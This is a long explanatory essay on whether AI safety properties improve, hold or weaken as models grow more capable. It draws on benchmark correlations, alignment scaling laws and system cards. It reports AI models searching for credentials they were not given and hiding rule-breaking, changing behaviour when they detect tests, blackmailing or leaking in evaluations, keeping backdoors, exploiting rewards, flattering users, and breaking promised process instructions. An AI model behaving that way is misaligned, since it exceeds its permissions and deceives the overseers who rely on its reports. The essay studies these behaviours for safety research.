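# Which AI safety properties strengthen, hold or weaken as capability grows

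## What it means for a safety property to carry over

Researchers can test only the AI systems that exist, and developers replace those systems every few months with more capable ones. Researchers therefore have to infer whether next year's model will be safe from what they know about this year's, and whether that inference holds depends on what makes this year's model safe.

A safety property is a feature of an AI system, or of its surroundings, that makes serious harm less likely. Examples include a good grasp of what users are asking for and running the system on a computer with no internet connection. Capability is how well a system performs across many tasks. Nobody observes it directly, so people rely on stand-ins such as the size of the model, the computing power used to train it, or its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado,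 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) take a stricter definition from the psychology of testing, in which a capability is a hidden quantity that explains and predicts success across tasks, and more of it always makes success more likely. A benchmark score is a cruder measure because it also depends on the mix of questions in the benchmark.

Propensity is what a system tends to do when it could do otherwise. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put the contrast informally: a capability is what the system can do, a propensity what it tends to do. The difference shows up in the mathematics. In the standard model of test-taking, the probability of success on a question is

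$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

where θ is the system's capability, b the difficulty of the question, a the sharpness of the transition from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Raise θ and P goes up, always. For propensities Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that success is likely only inside a band. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The even chance is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), and a system can miss it by being too reckless or by being slightly too timid.

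So we can't yet infer from a model's greater capability where it sits on the scale from reckless to timid. The same paper's experiments partly support this. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in performance. But the researchers produced the differences in propensity by prompting, and one of the four propensities they tested was a preference for red over blue. Propensity can evidently vary among systems of similar capability, but the experiments don't show whether the two tend to change together as developers build stronger models.

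A carryover argument is an argument that a system's safety at one capability level gives reason to expect safety at a higher one. Companies make arguments like this in official documents. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, wrote a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 so that the analysis would extend to later models with similar capabilities and risk profiles. It found that Claude Opus 4.1 met these conditions and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. This is a cautious form of carryover because it states when the earlier conclusion stops applying, while bolder versions omit that limit.

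### Three groups of properties

A strengthening property should improve as capability grows, with no extra safety effort. Understanding an instruction is the plain example. Someone asks a weak model to clear out the old test files, and it deletes tests the project still needs because it failed to work out which files the person meant. A more capable model makes this mistake less often, since working out what people mean is part of what capability is. (Whether it then does what they meant is a separate matter.)

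Having a particular goal is a neutral property, meaning that growing capability by itself neither improves nor harms it. For example, a chess program's goal is to win, and a stronger program has the same goal but achieves it more often.

A weakening property should erode as capability grows, unless someone adds another safeguard. For example, a model that cannot design a weapon is safe in that respect no matter who asks or what the model is inclined to do. This is a fairly strong kind of safety, but it ends when a successor model can design one.

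In these definitions, "should" refers to the direction a property takes by default, if capability rises and developers keep using the same safety methods. Developers change their methods all the time, so the default can be hard to observe. A weakening property may look steady for years because developers keep compensating for the decline, and an improvement may come more from new training than from greater capability. For example, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical document that accompanies the model, reports that early versions took reckless shortcuts, that the company adjusted the training several times in response, and that the final version behaved much better. Because the training changed, this improvement does not show what greater capability alone would have done.

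A "neutral" property can still change between models, because training can give a new model somewhat different tendencies for reasons unrelated to its capability. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview in tests of its behavior, though better than most earlier Claude models. The gap is small and Anthropic was testing its own models, but the result doesn't fit a pattern of steady improvement from each model to the next.

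### The property, the test and the risk

When people call a new model "safer", they may mean that it has some safety property to a greater degree, that it did better on a test, or that the overall chance of harm from using it has fallen. These can diverge, as all three did with Mythos Preview.

Anthropic delayed its staff's use of the model as an agent (a program that carries out multi-step work on a computer) for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. The team found no sign of coherent bad goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behavior appeared later, in monitored use inside the company. Early versions searched for login credentials that nobody had given them, and in rare cases hid what they had done after breaking a rule. The assessments missed a tendency that was already present. Anthropic says its automated tests don't imitate long sessions on networked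 computers well, and that the worst actions were so rare that detecting them would take a very large sample.

A test can also become less reliable as models improve, even if the safety property it measures doesn't change. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now tell an evaluation from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and alter their behavior accordingly. Anthropic estimated from Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral test suite. The company judged this low enough to keep trusting its overall picture, which seems reasonable given its other evidence, but a model too weak to notice the test would not have caused this problem.

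A model can be better aligned, meaning that it acts more as its developers and users intend, and still pose more risk. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, on essentially every dimension it could measure, but also as probably the one posing the greatest alignment-related risk. The system card compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs. A more capable model does more damage when it goes wrong, it often works in ways that ordinary users find harder to follow, and people are tempted to watch it less because it is useful.

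Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) splits the risk into the chance that the model attempts a harmful action and the chance that the attempt succeeds. The first depends largely on the model's propensity, and the second depends on its capability relative to the monitoring and security around it. One should also count the model's opportunities to cause harm. Suppose a new model takes a dangerous shortcut half as often per task, and its users like it enough to give it five times as many unsupervised tasks. It then takes two and a half times as many dangerous shortcuts in total, even though the property improved and any fair test would show that.

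A risk rating partly reflects how much the raters know, so it can also change when nothing about the model has. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to its own increased uncertainty, following disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

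### Robustness to scale

In 2015, before any of these models existed, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a test of whether safety would survive growth in capability. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, he asked designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the result would be a disaster, then only the AI's ignorance and weakness had been preventing it, and Yudkowsky thought designers should treat that as a bug. He compared it to rocket software that would crash under a rare alignment of four planets, which NASA would fix however many years off the alignment was. He accepted defenses based on guesses about what an AI cannot do, such as a metal enclosure to block radio signals, but only as a backup that the main defenses did not depend on.

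Garrabrant (2018) described this in more general terms in *Robustness to Scale*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. A proposal for building a safe AI is robust to scale if it still works, or at least fails gracefully, when the system's capabilities change. Garrabrant distinguished three ways they can change.

A safety proposal is robust to scaling up if it does not depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. One way to check is to ask what would happen if the AI fully maximized whatever it is optimizing for. In one example, the designers expect the AI to do a task in a certain way, but it becomes smart enough to find a different and disastrous way. In another, they give the AI an incentive to do one thing and add restrictions so that the best way of doing it has a side effect they want. A more capable version finds a way around the restrictions, and the side effect disappears.

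A safety proposal is robust to scaling down if it does not depend on the AI being powerful enough. Garrabrant imagined a system that predicts what humans would approve of and acts only on those predictions. It behaves well if the predictions are perfect, but if they are poor, the errors can multiply, particularly if the design combines many predicted humans, and the system may end up pursuing what looks like a random goal.

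Robustness to relative scale concerns differences in capability between the parts of a system. If one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems, a suggester that has become more capable than the checker may find plans that exploit the checker's blind spots. Garrabrant and Abram Demski restated all this later in 2018 in a series for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and added an example from ordinary machine learning. In a generative adversarial network, two networks train against each other, one producing fakes and the other detecting them, and the training signal vanishes if either gets too strong.

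The three groups classify the individual properties a proposal depends on, while Garrabrant classified whole proposals, so the two schemes do not match one to one. The closest link is with scaling up. A proposal that depends on a weakening property fails when the AI scales up, because the AI no longer has the inability the proposal relied on. The example of the disastrous new method shows that a neutral property can also be involved. The AI's goal was faulty from the beginning and did not get worse, but people were safe because the AI had not found the harmful method. Once it found one, the fault in the goal began to matter.

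Properties that strengthen with capability are more likely to fail in less capable systems. The system that predicts human approval, for example, relies on accurate prediction, which improves with capability. The least capable systems may not be the most dangerous, though, because an AI that understands little and can do little may be useless, which MIRI counts as an acceptable way to fail. The risk is probably greatest at intermediate capability, where a system can already act effectively on a mistaken idea of what people want.

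Properties that depend on relative scale do not belong to any one group. "The checker catches bad plans" gets stronger as the checker improves and weaker as the suggester does, so sorting it requires saying whose capability is rising. In a comment under Garrabrant's post, a reader called adamShimi doubted that robustness to relative scale was as fundamental as the other kinds. adamShimi saw no general reason to expect the parts of a system to differ much in power, especially in adversarial training, where both sides learn by the same method. This is a fair point about many designs, and developers can often measure the gap between two parts directly. It is less reassuring when the parts need different skills, because the same amount of training may improve finding flaws in a plan and hiding them at different speeds.

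Some people doubted the value of scaling down, because it can look like a complaint about methods that work in the limit at a time when nobody has such a method. *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), from the London AI company Conjecture, describes a change of mind on this. It recommends the idea as a check on any claim that one technique would be enough by itself. For example, some researchers had argued that alignment reduces to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because full insight into a model's thinking would let people catch every problem in advance. That argument fails if the insight is very good but misses something relevant, even if the technique is still well worth having. Conjecture considers a weaker safety method, whereas Garrabrant considered a weaker AI. In Garrabrant's example these are the same, because the AI's predictions are the safety method.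 They can differ in other cases, since making a model more capable does not by itself fix a flawed tool for interpreting it.

A proposal can still be useful without being robust. Garrabrant accepted that people might have to make do with fairly fragile systems and keep their capabilities within safe limits, but he worried about such plans because he expected large jumps in capability to come quickly. MIRI's condition for relying on such a system is that "you need strong reason to think you're at the right scale."

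### What a safety record supports

Suppose a model has worked for a year without causing serious harm. If the reason is that it understands its instructions well, a more capable successor should understand them at least as well. If the reason is that it has a harmless goal, the forecast depends mainly on whether the next round of training instills the same goal, rather than on the successor's extra capability. If the model was unable to do the harmful thing, the clean year is almost no evidence about a successor that can. The record is the same in all three cases, so it isn't enough on its own to choose between these forecasts.

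Actual safety records tend to mix these kinds of property. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic reasons that its earlier models were not capable enough to hide bad goals reliably across heavy use, so such goals would have produced warning signs. It saw none, and concluded that its way of building models tends not to produce dangerous goals. That conclusion is about a neutral property, but the evidence for it depends on a weakening one, the inability to hide bad goals. Anthropic gave the argument some weight for Mythos Preview, but less than for previous models, because the jump in capability was larger than before. That seems right. The lack of warning signs in the older models is still decent evidence about their goals and the methods used to build them, but it would be much weaker evidence in a model that could hide its goals.

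## How a property is assigned to a group

A clean safety record looks much the same whatever produced it, so it doesn't show which group a property belongs to. To find out, people can reason about what the property depends on, or test models of different capability and see whether the scores rise, hold or fall.

### Reasoning about what a property depends on

Assigning a property to a group starts with identifying what makes the harm less likely. If it is an ability the model has, the property should strengthen as capability grows, and if it is an ability the model lacks, the property should weaken. If it is a choice the model makes, such as turning down a request it could easily fulfill, the property is neutral.

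When safety comes from a safeguard outside the model, the safeguard's group depends on whether a more skillful model could get around it. A law that makes developers pay for damage applies equally to strong and weak models, so it is neutral. A reviewer who reads the model's code for hidden flaws protects people only while they can find those flaws, so that protection weakens as models become more skillful.

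It helps to imagine the relevant ability as unlimited, much as in Yudkowsky's omnipotence test for a whole system. A model with unlimited understanding would never misread an instruction, and one with unlimited hacking skill would get out of any computer that had a flaw. Neither would have a different goal just because it had become more able. This method shows whether a property strengthens, holds or weakens without any guesses about how fast capability will grow, so it doesn't show when a protection will fail. It can also miss cases where a property gets worse for several generations of models before it gets better.

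The method is harder to apply to properties that depend on several things at once. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Resistance to jailbreaks depends partly on spotting the trick, which a more capable model should do better, and partly on how strongly the model is disposed to refuse, which needn't change with capability. A weak model may also be tricked into giving instructions for a bomb and still cause no harm, because it doesn't know how to make one. That protection disappears as the model learns more. Reasoning is enough to identify these three factors, but not to determine their combined effect.

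People also tend to argue about whole research fields, where almost any conclusion can sound plausible. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) collects arguments of this kind. One argument for expecting smarter models to resist deliberately misleading inputs is that a superintelligent AI obviously wouldn't fall for trivial tricks. An opposing argument is that humans are intelligent and still see optical illusions. Some people expect smarter models to be less biased because they will understand racism better and so avoid it when told to, while others expect them to imitate the prejudices in their training data more closely. Ren and colleagues thought such arguments were a poor guide and proposed measuring instead.

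### The capabilities correlation

Their method needs a single number for each model's general capability. They took 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense, and put the scores in a matrix B with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate.

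They then calculated the first principal component of the matrix. This is a set of weights, one for each benchmark, chosen so that the weighted sum of a model's scores varies as much as possible from model to model. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so the weighted sum works as an overall measure of capability:

$$\text{capability score}_i = \sum_j B_{ij} w_j$$

Here i is the model, j the benchmark and w the weights. The researchers did this separately for 26 chat models, trained to follow instructions, and 27 base models, trained only to predict text. The component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in benchmark results among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. Scores for the chat models ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

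The last step was to run a safety benchmark on the same models, turn the scale round where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer, and compare the two rankings. The Spearman correlation does this using only each model's rank:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's rank in capability and its rank in safety. (This form assumes no ties.) If the most capable model is also the safest, and so on all the way down, ρ is 1. If the order is exactly the opposite, ρ is −1. Ren and colleagues call the result the capabilities correlation and write it as a percentage, so 78.7% means 0.787.

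A high positive correlation can be read as a sign that a property strengthens as capability grows, a correlation near zero as a sign that it is neutral, and a strong negative correlation as a sign that it weakens. Some of the results are sorted this way below.

| Test | What a high score means | Chat models | Base models | Suggested group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 88.8% | 90.5% | Strengthening |
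| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral judgments | 82.2% | 70.3% | Strengthening |
| MT-Bench | Gives helpful answers in conversation | 78.7% | 64.2% | Strengthening |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 14.1% | Neutral |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less preference for stereotypes | 28.5% | −31.6% | Neutral |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% | −61.5% | Neutral (chat) |
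| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% | −79.2% | Neutral (chat) |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −65.6% | Weakening |
| Weapons knowledge, chemistry | Lacks knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81.1% | −90.8% | Weakening |
| Weapons knowledge, cybersecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% | −88.4% | Weakening |
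| Weapons knowledge, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −92.5% | Weakening |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined closely tracked general capability. They worried about "safetywashing", where a developer trains a bigger model, sees its safety scores rise and presents this as safety research. This could happen with QuALITY, for example. Researchers had used it in experiments on supervising AIs that know more than their supervisors, but it measures reading comprehension.

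The boundaries between the groups are less exact than they appear in the table. The researchers treated anything below 40% as a low correlation. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety test at that level is hardly distinct from a capability test. But the researchers set no matching cut-off for negative values. They described −49.9% on MACHIAVELLI, a text-adventure test of power-seeking and harmful behavior, as low, but counted −66.8% for sycophancy as a real decline. If 40% were the limit in both directions, MACHIAVELLI would move into the weakening group, and so would a jailbreak test that scored −42.8%. With 26 independent models, a correlation needs to be around 39% in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance (at the usual 5% level). These models weren't independent, since eight were Qwen-1.5 models of different sizes, so the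 real threshold is probably higher.

The same property can also seem to weaken in one set of models and look roughly neutral in another because the models were trained differently. In the jailbreak rows, resistance to human-written jailbreaks fell steeply with capability in base models but much less in chat models. A plausible reason is that the base models had not been trained to refuse, so weak ones failed to give harmful help mainly because they couldn't. Chat training added a tendency to refuse that did not depend on the model being weak.

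### Later repetitions

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models' scores were bunched together and four with formatting problems, then compared the rankings on the rest.

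Part of the older pattern remained. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other, and the correlation with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024, which is some evidence that the pattern isn't limited to one generation of models.

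The study also found that tests meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently, which is a reason to be careful with any single correlation. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between two tests better than a shared concept did. For instance, one multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal tests in which an AI judge graded free answers. Many capability benchmarks are also multiple-choice, so part of a capabilities correlation may come from the format.

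Results for agents are more mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured capability with two tests of factual knowledge and put models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. The more capable models behaved somewhat worse, with a correlation of −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 among 40. These estimates are uncertain enough that the underlying relationship may not have changed, but the first is too unreliable to support a strong conclusion.

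Wang and colleagues also compared models from the same developer. The correlation varied in sign, averaging −0.14 for the blackmail and leaking test and +0.26 for a jailbreak test. After they adjusted for capability, differences between developers still accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the blackmail rankings and over half in the jailbreak rankings. These results are about what one would expect for a neutral property. However, the study included only a few models from each developer, and knowledge tests are a narrow measure of what an agent can do.

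Two other comparisons had similar results. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which gave models the chance to use harmful tools, the correlation between safe behavior and a popular ranking of general quality was only about 0.10. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, compared newer models with older ones in the same family. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on the average harm score, where higher is safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 higher on the harm score.

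*LPS-Bench* (2026) is an exception to the weak correlations found elsewhere. It tests agents that operate a computer through long tasks, and models that followed instructions better generally took safer routes. The trend was clearest among proprietary models, and the researchers partly credit safety training for it, so it may reflect which companies build the strongest models more than capability itself.

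### How fast the cost of safety grows

A correlation shows which way a property has moved but not how hard it would be to correct. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposed measuring the correction directly. For each risk, the burden B is the effort that a given training method needs to bring a model down to a fixed rate of bad behavior, and the hypothesis is that it follows a power law:

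$$B = aN^{\alpha}$$

N stands for capability, measured in practice by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). The constant a sets the starting cost, and the exponent α sets how fast the cost grows.

If N grows tenfold, the burden grows by a factor of about 4 (10^0.6) when α is 0.6 and about 16 (10^1.2) when α is 1.2. Suppose the developer's total budget also grows tenfold, and correcting this risk used to take 5% of it. The share falls to about 2% with α at 0.6 and rises to about 8% with α at 1.2. Another tenfold increase in both N and the budget brings the shares to about 0.8% and 12.6%.

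This is why the threshold is at α = 1. Below it, the correction takes a shrinking share of the budget, and Canale says that scaling helps; above it, the share grows without limit. This threshold assumes a budget proportional to N. If the budget grows only as N^β, the threshold moves to β, so a company whose safety budget grew with the square root of model size would fall behind at α = 0.6. If B counts the number of failures and each failure also gets more expensive to fix as models grow, the exponent of that growth has to be added to α before comparing it with the threshold.

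Canale reported two studies. The first reanalyzed public data on Pythia models, a set of small language models that researchers had turned into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and then trained repeatedly on attacks against them. It measured the burden as the computing power needed to cut the attacks' success rate to 10%. The second study trained Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with the same method and measured how much training each needed to stop giving false answers, stop giving risky answers about its own goals (for example, that it would want more power), or stop echoing the user's opinions. It also planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior activated by a particular trigger, in models of five sizes and tried to remove it.

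| Risk | Largest model | Exponent α | 95% interval, adjusted for several tests | Canale's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on spam classifiers | 2.6 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scaling helps |
| False answers | 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated dispositions | 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 72 billion | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
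| Backdoor, trigger known | 14 billion | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | 14 billion | No estimate | – | Undetermined |

When the trainer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at all five sizes, but without that knowledge, up to 4,096 examples removed it at only one. The estimate for the unknown trigger is missing because there were too few successes to fit a curve.

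The exponents do not determine which of the three groups a property belongs to. Before any correction, the share of sycophantic answers rose from 61% in the smallest Qwen model to 96% in the largest, so resistance to sycophancy was clearly weakening in this family. But the number of examples needed to correct it stayed roughly flat up to 7 billion parameters, then fell at 14 and 32 billion. The extra safeguard that a weakening property needs may therefore take fairly few examples.

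Some of the many limits Canale lists affect the main results. The exponents were higher among the larger models. Excluding models below 3 billion parameters raised the exponent for stated dispositions from 0.48 to 0.71, and near 72 billion parameters the local estimates for both dispositions and false answers were close to 1, with wide uncertainty. Larger models also started closer to the target for false answers. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own starting rate, the exponent on a comparable measure rose from 0.09 to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined. In the classifier study, the smaller models went through more rounds of training, which probably made them appear to need more training than they did and made the exponent look lower.

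We should expect exponents to rise if a risk is a mixture of problems that grow at different rates, because the slow-growing ones can dominate among small models and the fast-growing ones later. Suppose the total is 100N^0.5 + N^1.2. Fitting a single power law gives an exponent of 0.52 between N = 1 and N = 10, but 1.01 between 1,000 and 10,000. The first estimate would be much too optimistic for larger models, even though the risk follows the same formula throughout.

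The Qwen tests also used questions with two possible answers, so a model may partly have learned the format. The cost includes training but not finding the problems. Canale makes no claim about the leading models, which seems right because the largest model tested had 72 billion parameters. The studies are more useful for showing that such exponents can be measured than for the particular values.

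Canale also reviewed earlier research on how risks change with size. The results are inconsistent even within a single kind of risk.

| Risk | Got worse in larger models | Got better in larger models | Flat or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | They needed fewer examples in the prompt to give in | Testers found models trained on human feedback harder to break | No link with size within families from 7 to 70 billion parameters |
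| Poisoned training data | More susceptible, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters | – | Safety training was fragile, with no reported size trend |
| Sycophancy | More agreement with users, in models up to 540 billion parameters | Less reliance on shortcuts in language, in one family that handles images | Common across chat assistants |
| Truthfulness and calibration | The largest early models were the least truthful | Stated confidence matched accuracy better | Accuracy rose while honesty did not |
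| Deception and backdoors | Backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models | With a very accurate lie detector in training, undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% | – |
| Exploiting flawed rewards | More capable agents often exploited them more | Larger models of human preferences were harder to exploit | Little dependence on the size of the model in training |

Most of these comparisons cover two to five model sizes from one family. The direction of the trend often depends on the method as well as the risk, so a question like "do jailbreaks get worse with scale?" probably has no single answer.

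### Relative scaling laws

One way to get cleaner evidence is to train the models specially, so that little besides scale differs between them. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text, using between 10^18 and 10^20 arithmetic operations. They wanted to know whether scale closes the gap between two things a model does or widens it. If the error on each falls as a power of the training compute F, then so does their ratio:

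$$G(F) = \frac{E_{\text{treatment}}(F)}{E_{\text{baseline}}(F)} = \gamma F^{\Delta\beta}$$

The treatment is what the researcher is studying, the baseline is what they compare it with, and γ is the initial disparity. Δβ is the baseline's rate of improvement minus the treatment's. If the baseline error falls as F^−0.15 and the treatment error as F^−0.10, then Δβ is 0.05, and a hundredfold increase in compute makes the ratio of treatment error to baseline error about 26% larger, even though both errors fall.

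For AI risks, Held and colleagues measured how much probability each model gave to the risky answer in 154 sets of questions that Anthropic had produced with language models. They sorted the questions into five clusters. Risky answers about self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication became more likely with compute, while those about scheming and resisting correction mostly did not. For each tenfold increase in compute, the change was between −0.06 and +0.02 percentage points for scheming and between −0.39 and −0.03 for resisting correction, depending on the training text.

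This is decent evidence that different kinds of "risk" don't all change together, and the controlled training makes differences between companies less likely to explain the result. But the models were small and had only been trained to predict text, and the study measured which statements they assigned high probability, not what they would do. The study left the effects of later training for future work, and turning a base model into a chat model made a large difference in Ren and colleagues' jailbreak tests.

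### Does reasoning predict the measurements?

Ren and colleagues concluded that "intuitive arguments are a poor predictor of empirical correlations", and their results show the problem with arguing about whole fields. ANLI, a set of reading questions that people wrote to fool older models, had a correlation of 81.5% with capability, while GCG had one of −28.4%. Researchers class both as adversarial robustness, so an argument that robustness in general improves with capability, or that it doesn't, would be wrong about one of them.

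However, the paper did not really test whether reasoning could predict the correlations. It listed arguments for and against working on each field and then reported the correlations, without recording a prediction for each benchmark and scoring it afterwards. Many of the arguments weren't about the sign of a correlation. For example, one argument it listed against robustness research is that malicious users are a distraction, because an advanced AI would kill everyone no matter who built it.

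Asking what each test depends on works rather better. ANLI depends on understanding sentences, and GCG largely on whether a model refuses. ETHICS measures moral knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI measures behavior. Ren and colleagues noticed this difference between knowledge and propensity too, but warned against relying on it without measuring. They skipped the arguments for weapons knowledge, since a test that rewards lacking a capability would obviously correlate negatively with capability. Those correlations were the strongest negative ones among their main results, so reasoning worked best where the property was simply an inability.

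It is easy to sort the tests correctly after seeing the answers, of course, and sycophancy is a real failure for the reasoning. Whether to flatter a user looks like a choice, so the expected correlation would be about zero, and the measured one was −66.8%. One can suggest that more capable models are better at guessing what people want to hear, but few would have bet on that in advance. (The trend has since reversed in some newer models, so the measurement wasn't a reliable forecast either.)

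Correlations have weaknesses too, and the worst is probably that they mix models from different developers. Suppose one developer's three models, from least to most capable, have safety scores of 30, 28 and 26. A second developer's three models are all more capable and had better safety training, and in the same order they score 60, 58 and 56. Within each developer, safety falls every time capability rises, so the correlation is −1. Across all six models, the correlation is +0.54. Someone who saw only the combined figure would classify the property as strengthening, even though the next model from either developer would probably be less safe than that developer's last.

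Small and narrow samples also make correlations unreliable. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between factual knowledge and the ability to recognize harmless agent behavior as harmless when they tested nine models, but only 0.16 with 20 models. On a jailbreak they tried, half of the models refused every request, so the test couldn't rank those models against each other. Ranks also hide the size of differences. MACHIAVELLI scores barely changed from one model to the next, so even a strong correlation there would have meant little in practice. The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of property. Ren and colleagues got 95.5% and 20.1% from two measures of calibration on the same chat models.

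Finally, a correlation covers only the models in the sample. When Ren and colleagues added GPT-4o to their comparison, it was clearly ahead of every open model they had tested, and today's models are much further ahead. Trends can also reverse. The largest models at first did worst on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.2%. To predict how a model more capable than any in the sample will behave, people have to assume that the trend continues, and they need some account of its cause to support that assumption. So measurement doesn't replace the reasoning, although it can show that the reasoning is wrong about existing models.

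Reasoning and measurement work best together when the reasoning divides a property into parts and researchers measure each one. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) did this for eight models that operate a phone. An agent can avoid doing harm at a risky moment because it chooses the safe action, or because it is too confused to do anything relevant. Agent tests often count both as safe. The researchers counted them separately and found that general skill with a phone correlated at 0.906 with taking any relevant action, but at only 0.239 with choosing the safe one. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked third in general skill and first in safe choices. Eight models is a small sample, but the result fits the reasoning. Harmlessness that comes from confusion should disappear as these agents improve, and there is little reason to expect safer choices to replace it unless developers train for them.

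## Properties expected to strengthen: comprehension, knowledge and calibration

Ordinary training improves some safety properties. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and it can't predict the next line of a chemistry textbook well without learning some chemistry. They then train it on tasks such as fixing code, where a model that misreads the request usually gets no reward. A company that cared only about selling a useful product, and not about safety, would still want its next model to understand and know more.

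Training improves whatever earns the reward, so it improves a safety property only if the model needs that property to do the task. Nearly every task requires comprehension and knowledge, but a model needs to follow every detail of a request or admit doubt only when somebody checks whether it does.

### Understanding an instruction and following it

Suppose someone asks a model for a summary of under 100 words with no commas, and gets 130 words and four commas. The model may have misread the request. Or it may have understood the request but been unable to count its own words, lost track of the limit while working on the content, or fallen back on a habit of writing long answers. Only misreading is a failure of comprehension, but an instruction-following test gives the same score in every case.

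Misreading now seems to be a fairly small part of the problem. Leading models score close to full marks on IFEval, a standard test of simple constraints such as word counts. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test, built from conversations in which the user makes four to ten requests and adds up to three format constraints along the way, all of which the final answer must satisfy. It includes a task only if a strong model met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts, so every task is possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 14 models tested, passing 48.4% of the tasks. The average was 25.1%.

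The same models met 90.6% of open-ended requirements, such as keeping up a persona, but only 37.5% of individual format constraints. A persona is if anything harder to interpret than an instruction to put a certain keyword at a certain position, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain most of the format failures. Forgetting doesn't either, since the models met constraints from the first turn as often as those from the last. What they found hard was controlling the exact form of the text, and doing so in several ways at once. On average they passed 33.4% of the tasks that had a single constraint, but 20.5% when there were two and only 12.5% when there were three, although each single constraint stayed about as easy to meet. (AI judges marked most of the open-ended requirements, and after allowing for chance they agreed with each other only moderately, so the 90.6% is less firm than the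 format figures.)

Similarly, in an experiment with poker hands in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), putting a decision rule into the prompt did not reliably make any of three models follow it. Claude Haiku seemed to know the rule but have difficulty applying it.

Models also follow rules less often when the rules go against what they do by default. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models coding tasks with a set of rules about how to work, and ran tasks without a rule to find their defaults. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of all the rules, but between 66.1% and 78.6% of the rules that went against their defaults. The average gap was 5.8 points. This understates the effect, because the figure for all the rules includes those that went against defaults, which made up about half of the verdicts. Compared with the remaining rules alone, the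 gap is around 12 points. Claude Opus 4.7 followed more of the rules that went against its defaults than any other model did, and still had one of the largest gaps, so skill doesn't seem to remove the effect.

These tests also miss instructions about process, which matter a lot for safety. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that an instruction to read each file individually leaves no trace in the finished text, so checking the text with a program can't show whether the model obeyed. The paper's central finding is that models promise to follow such instructions and then don't. "Ask me before you delete anything" is also an instruction about process, and a good score on word-count instructions is little evidence that a model will follow it.

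### Does better reasoning bring better compliance?

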